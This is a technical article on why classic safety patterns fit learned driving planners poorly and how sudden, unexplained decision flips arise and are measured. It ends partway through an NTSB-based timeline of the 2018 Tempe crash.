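# Applying safety design patterns to learned driving systems whose decisions can change without apparent cause

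## What a sudden change of decision is, and what safety patterns assume

Many times a second, an automated car's software takes in camera images, and often radar or lidar data, and produces a trajectory, which is a planned sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. The steering, motor and brakes then follow that trajectory. In older designs, engineers wrote the rules that produced it. A learned planner is a neural network that has been trained on recorded or simulated driving to produce the trajectory or driving commands. If one network handles every step from sensor data to trajectory or commands, engineers call it an end-to-end model.

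Developers use learned planners because they can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. However, these planners can also flip. A flip is a large change in a driving system's decision, such as from cruising to hard braking, that no relevant change in the scene explains. Flips are difficult to handle with safety patterns, the reusable arrangements of components that engineers usually rely on to keep a system safe when one component fails. Engineers developed these patterns for components whose faults they could specify in advance, trace to a source and detect while the system was running.

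Let f be the planner and x and x′ be two inputs, such as camera frames taken a twentieth of a second apart. A flip occurs when x and x′ are nearly identical, f(x) and f(x′) differ greatly, and no difference between the two scenes justifies the new output. The last condition is the hardest to apply. When a distant traffic light turns red, only a few pixels change, but the car should brake. The distance between images is therefore not enough to define a flip. Someone has to judge what was relevant in the scene, and people may disagree.

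Many current planners choose from a list, which makes the mechanism easy to see. *DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scheme, in which a trained scorer rates each trajectory in a fixed vocabulary of candidates for the current scene, and the car drives the one with the highest score. The planner in *CoSel* (2026) builds its candidates by pairing a geometric path with a speed profile, and one of the speed profiles is a stop, so the same list can include both carrying on and stopping along the same path.

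Suppose a driving system picks the action with the highest score, and "carry on" scores 0.51 while "stop" scores 0.49. If the two scores swap in the next frame, each has changed by only 0.02, but the car goes from holding its speed to braking hard. The scores vary smoothly with the input, but the chosen action can change abruptly. If a small disturbance can move any score by at most η, it cannot change the decision when the highest score leads by more than 2η. With η at 0.02, the lead would have to exceed 0.04, and here it is only 0.02.

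Training can make this worse. Yao and colleagues point out that developers often use a threshold to label each training trajectory "safe" or "unsafe", so two almost identical trajectories can get opposite labels. A scorer trained this way becomes oversensitive near the threshold, where a slight variation can turn a selected trajectory into a rejected one. Their results also suggest that the order among the top-ranked candidates is unreliable. On a standard driving benchmark, the top-ranked candidate scored 91.9 points on average, while the best of the top four would have scored 94.5, close to a human driver's 94.8.

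Designers cannot solve the problem by forcing the output to vary smoothly, because some driving decisions are choices between separate options. A path halfway between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right would hit the obstacle. *SanD-Planner* (2026) describes a mobile robot that picked its best path afresh at every step, alternated between the two ways round an obstacle, and eventually hit it. When the developers also fed the planner the robot's previous velocity, the headings settled and the robot got past. Car planners have the same problem. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) notes that its own method scores candidates one by one, which does not directly keep consecutive plans consistent. A more varied set of candidates can amplify the inconsistency, according to *Drive-JEPA* (2026).

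### Four causes that look alike from outside

A decision can flip because the input is close to a decision boundary, as in a near-tie between candidates, but it can also flip because the planner depends on something in the scene that has no bearing on the right action. The clearest measurements of this dependence come from trajectory predictors, networks that forecast where other road users will go, rather than from planners. *CausalAgents* (2022) reports an experiment in which people marked the road users in a recorded scene that could matter to the forecast. Deleting all the others still changed the forecasts, sometimes because of vehicles far away.

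In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) repeated the deletion with two recent predictors. Removing the irrelevant road users changed the forecast error by an average of 12.7% for one predictor and 17.0% for the other. Removing the relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%, so the networks use relevant information as well as irrelevant information. These figures count changes in either direction, and some deletions improved the forecast. They also measure error in a forecast path, and a change of that size need not alter what a car does. But a planner that learns from similar data in a similar way could well respond to irrelevant road users too, and then a parked car dropping out of view at the edge of the image might be enough to change a close decision.

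The third cause is a cosmic particle or electrical disturbance, which can briefly turn a stored 0 into a 1. Engineers call this a bit flip, which is different from a flip in the sense used above but can cause one, because the error spreads through the network's arithmetic. Error-correcting codes protect memory against bit flips, but *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains that they traditionally don't cover the units that do the calculating. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) searched a driver-assistance network for the bits whose inversion would most distort the planned acceleration or steering. It then ran 400 simulated drives with such errors, each starting with the car at 35 mph and 50 metres behind another vehicle. The search shows what a hardware error could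 do to a plan, but doesn't estimate how often a stray particle would strike one of those bits.

Finally, a software update may have changed the planner, so a driver who meets an unfamiliar reaction at a familiar junction may be dealing with a retrained network. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, explain that training searches for a good setting of the network's parameters, and because many good settings exist, a second run can reach a different one even with the same data. Jost and colleagues tested this by training five copies of one predictor from different random starting points. Each copy was fairly consistent about which road users improved its forecasts, but agreement across the five copies was close to chance. Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, a survey of 248 studies, list the practical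 consequence as an open problem. Minor changes to the training data can radically change the learned rules, and engineers must then validate the whole model again.

All four kinds of change look the same to a passenger, but an engineer with a complete log can often tell them apart by replaying the recorded frames. A transient hardware error will not recur in the replay. If the decision changes with the new network but not with the old one, retraining is the likely cause. If the decision reverses when the engineer deletes a parked car from the input, the planner was depending on that car. If it reverses under almost any slight disturbance, the input was near a decision boundary. The categories overlap, because an irrelevant feature affects the decision most when the options are already nearly tied. For planners that draw random samples, the log must also include the random numbers.

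A sudden change of decision always has a cause, even when engineers cannot see it. A network performs a long but definite calculation, so the same input, parameters, random numbers and sound hardware give the same output. A successful replay identifies which input tipped the decision but does not explain why the network was so sensitive there, because people can neither formally analyse nor interpret most of the features a deep network learns, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023). The cause need not be a broken part or a programming error. *nn-dependability-kit* (2018), which presents a toolbox for engineering such networks, traces some unwanted behaviour entirely to the data-driven process. For example, a network can handle its training examples correctly but give odd results for inputs that fall between them.

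The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a learned component's training data as its real specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly, so that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. That assumption fails at a flip, and a test drive that passed a metre to the left of the flip would have missed it.

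### What each pattern takes for granted

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes how engineers used to assure safety-critical electronics by asking what happens when hardware fails at random or a designer makes a mistake. They could model how each component fails and trace the fault through the system to the dangerous action. Five safety patterns from that tradition recur in automated driving, and each depends on failures behaving in a certain way.

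The simplest pattern is the watchdog, a timer that a component must reset at regular intervals. If the component crashes or hangs, the timer runs out and the system restarts the component or switches to something else. A watchdog works when a failing component stops responding or responds late. It does not detect a planner that suddenly changes its decision, because the planner is still running normally and delivers its new trajectory on time.

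A range check compares an output with fixed limits. If a sensor reports a road speed of 900 km/h, software can discard the reading without knowing the true speed. The check assumes that any wrong value is also impossible or forbidden, but hard braking can be wrong without being either. A car must be able to brake at 6 or 8 m/s² when a child runs into the road, so the limits have to allow that command, and the check also passes it when the road is empty.

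Redundancy with voting runs several components side by side and follows the majority. In the classic version, three copies do the same job. If each fails with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, so a failure rate of one in a thousand per copy drops to about three in a million for the group. This result requires the failures to be independent. Three identical networks that receive the same frame will compute the same scores and change their decisions together, so the voter will detect no disagreement. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several redundant components fail at once for a shared reason. Identical copies still help against the stray particle, which strikes one processor and leaves the other two alone, but they don't help against a near-tie or a dependence on parked cars. For copies that differ, the extent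 to which separately built software fails independently is an old experimental question, discussed later with multi-channel designs.

The monitor-and-actuator pattern uses one channel and a separate monitor instead of identical copies. The channel, a complete path from sensing to a proposed trajectory, drives the car. The monitor, which is usually simpler, watches the channel's output and can block it. In a car with a learned planner, the monitor is typically a checker, a component that tests the planner's output against rules. The pattern assumes that someone can specify what a correct output is. For a brake controller, the specification may be a formula relating pedal pressure to braking force. But when a planner switches from "carry on" to "stop" on a road with a plastic bag on it, there is no specification for deciding which output was right.

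When any of these mechanisms detects a failure, it needs a fallback, which is the behaviour a system switches to when its normal output is rejected or lost. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* distinguishes systems that can reach a safe state at once by shutting down from systems that have to keep working for a while. A car's brakes are of the second kind, since they must degrade slowly enough for the driver to reach a safe place. A fallback assumes that the system has detected the failure and that the substitute behaviour is safer than the original. Flips make both assumptions less reliable. The system often does not detect a flip, and the most common fallback for a car is to slow down or stop, which is the same behaviour that a flip into braking produces without apparent cause. Rueß and Burton add that older practice ultimately relied on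 a responsible person taking over, but an emergency braking system has to react far faster than any person can.

### Serban's challenges and three directions

Serban's paper is an early attempt to explain systematically why such patterns fit learned components badly. The paper is about inherent uncertainty, Serban's term for the total uncertainty that machine-learned components bring into a system. Serban proposes dealing with it in the system's architecture as well as inside the network.

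The paper lists nine challenges. Several concern what engineers can no longer inspect. The model is opaque, there is little ordinary code to reason about, and having so few explicit parts makes it harder to trace errors back to wrong requirements. Others concern the size of the input space. Testing covers only a tiny part of it, formal verification is impossible or works only for small models, and even small departures from the training data can degrade the output. The remaining three directly affect the patterns above. Serban argues that range checks on the output are impossible because it is a probability distribution over a very large set of outcomes. In an end-to-end model, the only fault detection left is a watchdog that checks whether the system is online. Redundancy through different kinds of algorithm is not feasible either, because in many tasks only neural networks are accurate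 enough, and they share weaknesses.

The claim that range checks are impossible is too strong for planners. Serban's example is object recognition, where the output is a label and no label is out of range. A planner's output is a trajectory, measured in metres and seconds, so software can test whether it requires an impossible turn. This test still has a serious limitation, because most sudden changes of decision pass it.

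Serban then sketches three directions for new patterns, which differ in how much safety responsibility the learned component carries.

- **Delegated responsibility.** Other components take on all of it. Serban compares the arrangement to a thinker who may have unsafe ideas and a doer who carries them out only in safe form. A vision-based planner proposes a manoeuvre, and an executor with other sensors delays it or picks another path. A watchdog and identical copies are then enough for the network itself, at the price of a more complex executor.
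- **Partial responsibility.** The system uses the network's output but rejects it when confidence is low or when a simple check contradicts it. If a drone's network reports a bird at an altitude where birds do not fly, the altimeter is reason enough to discard the report or trigger a fail-safe mode.
- **Full responsibility.** The learned component must itself meet verified safety properties, as it might have to on a spacecraft too distant for timely help from Earth. In practice designers would choose a less powerful algorithm that they can verify. Serban considers this almost impossible for complicated tasks at the time of writing.

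In the earlier example, with scores of 0.51 and 0.49, delegation only moves the problem to the executor, which must now determine whether braking is needed. With partial responsibility, the near-tie can be detected from the scores, but waiting for a clearer result is also a driving decision, and a dangerous one at motorway speed. A network can also be confidently wrong both before and after a flip, with 0.9 for "carry on" in one frame and 0.9 for "stop" in the next.

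Serban states in the conclusion that "no pattern is yet presented" and leaves the development of patterns to future work. For some time, the work that followed was modest. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to March 2020, found four papers on design patterns for AI-based systems, including Serban's. For *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, Serban and Visser (2021) reviewed 42 articles, interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 48 software architects. They identified twenty tactics, which are smaller building blocks than patterns. They deliberately avoided the word "pattern" because the same problems recurred across projects but were solved differently. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) developed the idea of partial responsibility further. Its patterns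 let a system estimate how uncertain a particular output is while the car is running and adapt to that estimate, with a distance controller as the worked example.

### How far output checks can go

Salay and Czarnecki (2018) were more hopeful about existing safety methods. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, recommends software methods according to a function's risk level, from A (lowest) to D (highest). In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, they assessed whether each requirement in the standard's software part still made sense for a machine-learned component. They concluded that the requirements for error detection and recovery mostly did. Range checks and control flow monitoring work as before. Plausibility checks, data error detection and external monitors work to the extent that a partial specification exists. Diverse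 redundancy remains possible because developers can vary both the kind of model and the training data.

A partial specification is a rule that covers part of the task. Nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, but being less than eight feet tall is a necessary condition that a program can check. Salay and Czarnecki build several patterns on this idea. In a safety envelope, ordinary code enforces a safety requirement simple enough to specify fully, and the learned component can decide freely only within that requirement. In a simplex architecture, a cruder but verifiable component takes over when the learned one outputs low confidence. For example, it could then treat any object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian.

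They are less optimistic about the rest of the standard. A learned planner usually lacks both a specification and interpretability, and they calculated how many of the verification and testing methods still apply when one is missing, weighting each method by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it. About half still apply to a component that is interpretable but has no specification. If the component has a specification but isn't interpretable, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do.

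Serban objected that Salay and Czarnecki were too optimistic in assuming that one can check a learned algorithm's output and detect data errors, because research had shown that small perturbations of an input are very hard to detect. That research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network.

The objection is sound against input checks but much weaker against output checks. The inputs on either side of a flip may be two ordinary frames, with no error for an input check to find. An output checker can reject a trajectory through a wall without knowing what disturbed the planner. It is limited by the scope of its rule, as Salay and Czarnecki concede. For example, a rule might forbid hard braking unless an object lies within stopping distance. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, so the checker must know reliably whether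 those 75 metres are clear. It needs its own perception, because errors in the planner's perception would otherwise affect the checker too. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021), a defence of learned driving, accepts a similar limit. It holds that core safety tools should carry over "with some thoughtful adaptation", and that separate interpretable methods can guard against specific failures, though they cannot match a network's general decision-making. Measurements are therefore needed to establish how many dangerous outputs a given checker catches and how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

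### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, still a draft when Salay and Czarnecki were writing, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when low sun blinds a camera, an algorithm performs too poorly for the situation, or a driver misuses the system in a foreseeable way.

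The four causes of a flip are split between the two standards. A bit error in a processor is a malfunction, so it belongs under ISO 26262. A near-tie resolved the wrong way belongs under ISO 21448, because every part worked as built. Dependence on an irrelevant feature is harder to classify. It can be called a performance limitation, but it may also come from a badly chosen training set, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki count defects in the training set among the faults that ISO 26262 can already accommodate. An engineer who cannot find the cause of a flip therefore cannot say with confidence which standard applies.

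According to Salay and Czarnecki, the SOTIF draft relies on hazard analysis and tests of the whole vehicle, and sets no requirements for how developers build the software. ISO 26262 does set such requirements, but it assumes a complete specification, which lets a safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough) trace each behaviour back to the hazard it controls. End-to-end models fit this assumption worst because they have no separately developed parts to specify, and any internal structure an analyst finds in them may change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues concluded in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage the use of end-to-end models.

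## Driving models whose successive plans disagree

An engineer who has no specification to check a planned trajectory against can still compare it with the plan the car made half a second earlier. If the old plan went straight, the new one swerves left, and the road looks the same, the planner has changed its decision for no visible reason. Since 2025, several research groups have measured such disagreements and tried to reduce them.

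*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduced MomAD, an end-to-end driving model that extends SparseDrive. Both models pick the highest-scoring of several candidate trajectories. MomAD typically proposes 18, six for each of the navigation commands "left", "right" and "straight". Earlier planners of this kind could carry information about other road users from one frame to the next, but in each frame they scored a new set of candidates without using their previous choice.

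When a model rates two candidate plans almost equally, a passing lorry that hides a lane marking for one frame can make it switch from one plan to the other, then switch back when the marking reappears. The car starts to steer one way, corrects, and then corrects back. The problem comes from following one plan for half a second and another for the next half second, even though each may be drivable on its own.

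### Measuring the disagreement

Song and colleagues proposed Trajectory Prediction Consistency (TPC), a metric that measures the distance in metres between the current plan and the previous one over the future period both cover. Lower values are better. The printed formula is unclear about whether to average before or after taking the square root, but the published values of around half a metre fit an average distance per plan.

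*MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to MomAD, uses a closely related distance. It drops the earlier plan's waypoints whose time has passed, expresses the rest relative to the car's new position, and averages the distances between the two plans' waypoints for the same moments. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s plans to go straight on, with a waypoint every half second for three seconds. Half a second later it makes a new plan that moves left. The two plans share five moments, at which they lie 0.2, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.0 metres apart, so the distance between the plans is 8.0 / 5 = 1.6 metres.

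If the new plan brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the gaps are about 0.75, 3.0, 6.75, 11.7 and 16.7 metres, and the average is 7.8 metres. The average is the same whether the road is empty or a child has just run into it. A planner that kept to the same plan while heading for a wall would score zero, the best possible score.

The other common measure comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that takes scenes from recorded drives and simulates how a car would follow the planner's trajectory for four seconds. Its second version includes a score called extended comfort, which compares the simulated motion under two successive plans. *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same comparison into a planner. The comparison covers acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), yaw rate (how fast the car turns) and yaw acceleration. A pair of plans fails if the root-mean-square difference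 in any of these quantities, taken over the time both plans cover, exceeds its limit.

With a limit of 0.7 m/s² on the difference in acceleration, a pair of plans passes on that quantity if the old plan held its speed and the new one brakes at a steady 0.5 m/s². The pair fails if the new plan brakes at 1 m/s² or at 8 m/s², and the result does not distinguish the two cases. NAVSIM excuses some violations that the human driver in the recording also committed, but this helps little here because two successive plans cut from one recorded drive always agree. The earlier plan already includes braking that the driver had not yet decided on when that plan began.

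Testing a network against itself predates both metrics. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) altered camera images in ways that should not affect the steering, such as by blurring them or adding synthetic fog and rain. They ran three networks from a public self-driving competition on the original and altered images, and found thousands of cases where the steering angle changed by more than their tolerance. Those networks produced a steering angle but no plan for the following seconds, so the counts have little bearing on current planners.

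### How MomAD uses its previous plan

MomAD's remedy has two steps. In the first, it looks among the new candidates for the one closest to the previous plan. It measures closeness by Hausdorff distance, which for two sets of waypoints A and B is

d(A, B) = max( max over a in A of the distance to the nearest b, max over b in B of the distance to the nearest a ).

The measure is the largest distance from any waypoint on either trajectory to the nearest waypoint on the other. Song and colleagues prefer it to a point-by-point comparison because it reflects the shape of the whole path, which matters in turns.

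In the example above, the formula gives 5.0 metres for the candidate that carries straight on, 5.9 for the one that moves left and 16.7 for the emergency stop. Carrying on scores above zero because the new plan, made half a second later, reaches five metres further. MomADv2 removes this offset by comparing only waypoints for the same moment. MomAD therefore picks "carry on" and ranks the emergency stop last.

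The second step refines the chosen candidate. The network computes each candidate trajectory from a query, which is a list of numbers. MomAD combines the chosen query with the queries and scores from the previous frame, giving more weight to the stored ones that appear relevant. It then generates and scores a new set of candidates, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The previous plan influences these new candidates, but the car can still stop suddenly if a trajectory that does so scores highest.

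Song and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded city scenes of about 20 seconds each. Averaged over horizons of one to three seconds, TPC fell from 0.57 metres with SparseDrive to 0.54 with MomAD, while the share of plans that would have hit something rose from 0.08% to 0.09%. Most of nuScenes is straight driving, so they also selected 17 scenes with turns, which gave 680 samples. On those samples, TPC fell from 0.79 to 0.63 metres and the share of plans that would have hit something fell from 0.40% to 0.32%.

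The gain in consistency grew with the planning horizon. At six seconds in the turning scenes, TPC dropped by a third, from 2.90 to 1.93 metres. Predicted collisions dropped by 0.26 percentage points, from 2.57% to 2.31%. That is a relative reduction of about a tenth, not the 26% reported in the abstract, and amounts to roughly two plans in 680 samples.

Memory helped more when the images were poor. With simulated rain, SparseDrive's TPC rose to 0.83 metres, while MomAD's rose only to 0.67. Their predicted collision rates were 0.31% and 0.18%, respectively. This fits the explanation that a single bad frame can disrupt a planner that relies on that frame alone.

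The jumps do not come only from choosing between candidates. Two older planners in the same comparison, UniAD and VAD, each produce a single trajectory, yet their TPC values were higher, at 0.68 and 0.64 metres. A single trajectory can also fluctuate when the network's representation of the road fluctuates.

Bench2Drive is a set of 220 simulated routes on which the car's actions determine what it encounters next. MomAD completed 18.1% of the routes successfully and SparseDrive 16.7%, a difference of about three routes.

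### When the memory is wrong

A planner that relies on its previous plan will make fewer needless switches, but it may also keep a plan that is no longer right. This problem motivated MomADv2, whose developers point out that stored plans can mislead the planner when the navigation command changes, for instance from "straight" to "left", because the memory is then full of trajectories for a manoeuvre the car is no longer meant to make.

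They compared several kinds of memory in the same planner, measuring the rate of predicted collisions averaged over horizons of one to six seconds. The rate was 0.92% with no memory and rose to 1.01% when the planner simply mixed in its past queries. Restricting the memory to plans made under the same command lowered the rate to 0.89%, and further filters lowered it to 0.76%. One of these filters discards plans from before a break in the recording. Another matches each new candidate with the most similar old one and gives the old one less weight the further apart they are. On NAVSIM, four stored frames gave the best result of the five settings tested, and eight gave the worst.

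MomADv2 was also steadier than MomAD at horizons of four and five seconds. Its TPC was 1.04 metres at four seconds, compared with 1.19 for MomAD, and 1.32 metres at five seconds, compared with 1.45. At six seconds, both models had a TPC of 1.61 metres.

These filters check for a change of command, which is much easier to detect than a change in the scene. When a child runs into the road, the command is still "straight". The similarity filter offers some protection, since an emergency stop resembles none of the stored plans and the memory barely affects it. But candidate plans that keep driving do resemble the stored ones and still gain support from the memory, so the stop has to outscore them on the evidence of the latest frames. Song and colleagues acknowledge that MomADv2 depends on predefined commands and does not model uncertainty about how the scene will develop.

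A direct test would compare the same planner with and without memory when hazards appear suddenly. The closest published results are from Bench2Drive's emergency-braking scenarios. MomAD scored 18.0% on them, slightly below VAD (18.6%) and UniAD (21.7%), although its average over all five groups of scenarios was higher than theirs. MomADv2 scored 27.7% on emergency braking. The planners differ in many other ways, so MomAD's slightly lower score does not prove that memory delayed its braking. The results do show that steadier planning does not necessarily improve emergency braking, and MomADv2's score suggests that a planner can use memory and still brake promptly.

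*Echo Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ties the plan to the current scene instead of the previous plan. During training, the network predicts the future scene from its planned trajectory, then reconstructs the present scene from that prediction. A plan that does not fit the camera images makes the reconstruction worse, which training penalises. Because this check runs only during training, it cannot catch a bad change of plan on the road.

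### Higher scores, less consistent plans

Consistency between successive plans has little effect on the scores researchers use to rank planners. NAVSIM's second version multiplies a weighted average by four terms for serious failures: at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. In the average, progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and the two comfort terms each have a weight of 2. Extended comfort, the comfort term that compares plans from successive frames, therefore makes up an eighth of the average. A planner that was otherwise perfect but whose plans disagreed in every pair of frames would still score 87.5 out of 100.

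*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* shows what can result. Its planner, DriveSTA, learned from about 103,000 recorded scenes, and a larger version also learned from 129,000 synthetic ones. The extra training raised the overall score on NAVSIM's hard test from 50.8 to 56.1. In the part of the test that continues each scene with rendered images, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 89.7 to 94.4, but extended comfort fell from 70.6 to 32.3. Extended comfort has a weight of one eighth, so its fall lowered the score for this part by at most about five points, which the safer driving more than offset.

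The developers blame the candidate-by-candidate scoring mentioned earlier, but their data suggest a further reason. Almost half of the alternative trajectories they generated for the recorded scenes received a perfect score. A network trained on such labels should give many candidates nearly tied scores.

The developers trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of the drop. The results they quote for other planners are mixed. When DrivoR's developers added training data, its extended comfort score also fell, from 76.2 to 44.7, while its overall score rose from 48.3 to 54.6. DriveZero's extended comfort score was already low and rose slightly, from 41.3 to 44.0.

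Chen and colleagues isolated one contributing factor, the number of candidates a planner can choose from. They took 64 fixed candidates per scene from DrivoR and varied how many were available to the planner. With one candidate, the overall score was 40.0 and 45.2% of successive plans were consistent. With all 64, the score rose to 54.6 and consistency fell to 40.2%. More candidates let the planner make a better choice in each frame, but also give it more ways to depart from its previous plan.

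They then added the comparison with the previous plan to the selection, without retraining anything. At these settings, consistency rose to 57.8% and the overall score also rose, to 56.7. Some of the gain in consistency was inevitable, because the planner now selected for the quantity that the test measured. The consistency figures also come from a separate set of frame pairs in which the earlier plan was always the original planner's choice, so they do not show how the modified planner would behave over a long drive, where it would compare each new plan with its own previous one.

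The table compares several planners on NAVSIM's standard test. TransFuser is an older design that produces a single trajectory. *ActWorld-JEPA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published three months after MomADv2, predicts how the scene would develop under each candidate trajectory and adjusts the scores accordingly. Researchers have combined the scene scores in slightly different ways, so small gaps in the middle column mean little.

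| Planner | Overall score | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 76.7 | 87.2 |
| MomADv2 | 87.9 | 91.7 |
| DriveSTA, larger version | 91.3 | 73.2 |
| ActWorld-JEPA | 91.6 | 85.0 |
| Code WAM | 92.1 | 87.9 |

Code WAM has the highest overall score here and good consistency, so a designer does not have to give up one for the other. But a designer who picks a planner by overall score alone could easily end up with consistency as low as DriveSTA's 73.2, and would have to check the component scores to notice.

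### Buridan's Principle

Even a better planner may be unable to eliminate these jumps altogether, for a general reason that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave in *Buridan's Principle*, a paper written in 1984 and published in 2012. The principle holds that no mechanism can guarantee to choose between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on something that varies continuously. The name comes from the fable of a donkey that stands exactly halfway between two piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

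One pile is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the donkey can start at either pile or anywhere between them. If it starts at a pile, it stays there eating and is still there a minute later. If its position after a minute varies continuously with its starting position, as physical motion normally does, then the position after a minute must take every value between 0 and 1 as the starting point moves from one pile to the other. Some starting point therefore leaves the donkey between the piles. The same is true after an hour, but for a different starting point.

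The same holds for a car that has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If its path depends continuously on where it starts, some starting point leads into the obstacle. A rule such as "stop if still undecided" helps in practice, but it adds another choice, between "decided" and "undecided", which has its own boundary.

A digital planner avoids the donkey's indecision within a single frame, because it compares two rounded numbers and always has an answer by the end of the frame. However, its answers do not vary continuously with its inputs. Some almost identical inputs produce opposite answers, and no amount of training can remove that boundary while both answers remain possible. The planner repeats the comparison in every frame, so if the car stays near the boundary, noise can keep reversing the answer. The car then weaves towards the obstacle and, like the donkey, fails to settle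 on either option.

Remembering the previous choice can reduce the weaving. Suppose the planner adds 0.05 to the score of the side it chose last time. With "left" at 0.51 and "right" at 0.49, small disturbances no longer matter, because "right" must lead by more than 0.05 before the car switches. This moves the switching point but doesn't remove it. If a cyclist appears on the left and "right" leads by 0.04, the car stays on the left, and at 0.06 it switches as abruptly as before. Engineers can't read the size of this bonus in MomAD, because its memory works through learned queries. Code WAM has a visible weight for agreement with the previous plan, which an engineer can at least adjust and test.

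For most of a drive one option is clearly better, and Lamport's principle does not predict how often a car will come close to such a boundary. But the principle does affect what developers can reasonably require. A planner choosing between left and right cannot meet the requirement that it never change its decision because of a tiny change in the input. A developer can instead require the planner to choose early, while both sides are still safe, and to reverse the choice later only for a substantial reason.

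### From unstable plans to crashes

A planner can also postpone the choice. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner that does this against one that doesn't. A neural network forecasts where other road users will go, and a conventional planner computes the car's trajectory from the forecasts. One planner considers only the most probable forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, keeps several plans for different forecasts but forces them to share the same first steps, so the car can wait to see which forecast comes true. Waiting has its own drawbacks, as the Tempe crash will show.

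Bouzidi and colleagues combined both planners with six learned predictors in 50 simulated 15-second scenes with close interactions. Two of the predictors, both versions of the Autobot network, changed their forecasts from one step to the next about twice as much as the other four. With the simple planner, the average driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.69 for the four steadier predictors and 0.58 for the two Autobots. With the contingency planner, the scores were about 0.84 and 0.80. Unstable forecasts therefore lowered the simple planner's score by more than twice as much as the contingency planner's. They suggest that Autobot's forecasts kept changing order because several had nearly equal probabilities, the same kind of near-tie as before but in a different component.

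The Autobots were also less accurate than the other networks, which makes the effects of steadiness and accuracy hard to separate. A cruder predictor helps to distinguish them. It extrapolated each road user's present motion and ignored the road layout, so its forecasts were far less accurate but very steady. It scored 0.70 with the simple planner, level with the best learned predictor, and 0.75 with the contingency planner, the lowest score of any predictor with that planner. Steadiness seems to matter at least as much as accuracy for a planner that relies on a single forecast.

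With the simple planner, however, instability made no visible difference to how often the car caused a collision. It did so in 14% of the scenes for both Autobots and in 10% to 16% for the steadier networks. The steady but crude predictor had the highest rate, at 18%. In 50 scenes, a single collision changes the rate by two percentage points, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

The other benchmarks are no better suited to predicting crashes. The nuScenes validation set contains 150 scenes, or about 50 minutes of driving, whereas human drivers usually go for years without a crash. The planner also doesn't control the car in these tests. The next frame comes from the human driver's recording whatever the planner proposes, so a jump between plans has no effect on what happens next. A "collision" is an overlap between a planned path and the recorded position of another road user.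 An average such as TPC can also hide the rare event that matters most, since a single jump of 10 metres among 1,000 pairs of plans adds only one centimetre to the average.

The scoring rules also have a more specific gap, because they do not count the rear-end collision that a flip into hard braking is most likely to cause on a real road. NAVSIM and the simulator that Bouzidi and colleagues used count only collisions for which the planner's car is at fault. In Bouzidi and colleagues' scenes and in NAVSIM's standard test, the surrounding vehicles also replay their recorded movements and cannot react. If the car brakes hard when the road ahead is clear, the vehicle behind drives into it, and the collision score does not change. Other road users do respond in the continuations of NAVSIM's hard test, but the score still excludes collisions that are not the car's fault.

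## The Tempe crash of 2018: changing labels and a one-second delay

A simple way to avoid braking hard for nothing is to wait a moment and check that the hazard is still there, as Uber's test cars did in 2018. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph) when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but did not plan to slow down for her until the last 0.2 seconds.

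The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car carried lidar, radar and cameras, and its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). The car was in the right-hand lane, and the woman was walking from its left to its right. The table converts the recorded speeds to metres per second.

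| Seconds before impact | Speed (m/s) | Label | Predicted path | Car's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 19.8 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No change |
| 5.2 | 19.9 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | 20.0 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | 20.0 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 20.0 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | At 3.6 s, slow gently for a right turn ahead |
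| 2.6 | 19.9 | Bicycle | Stationary | No change |
| 2.5 | 19.9 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No change |
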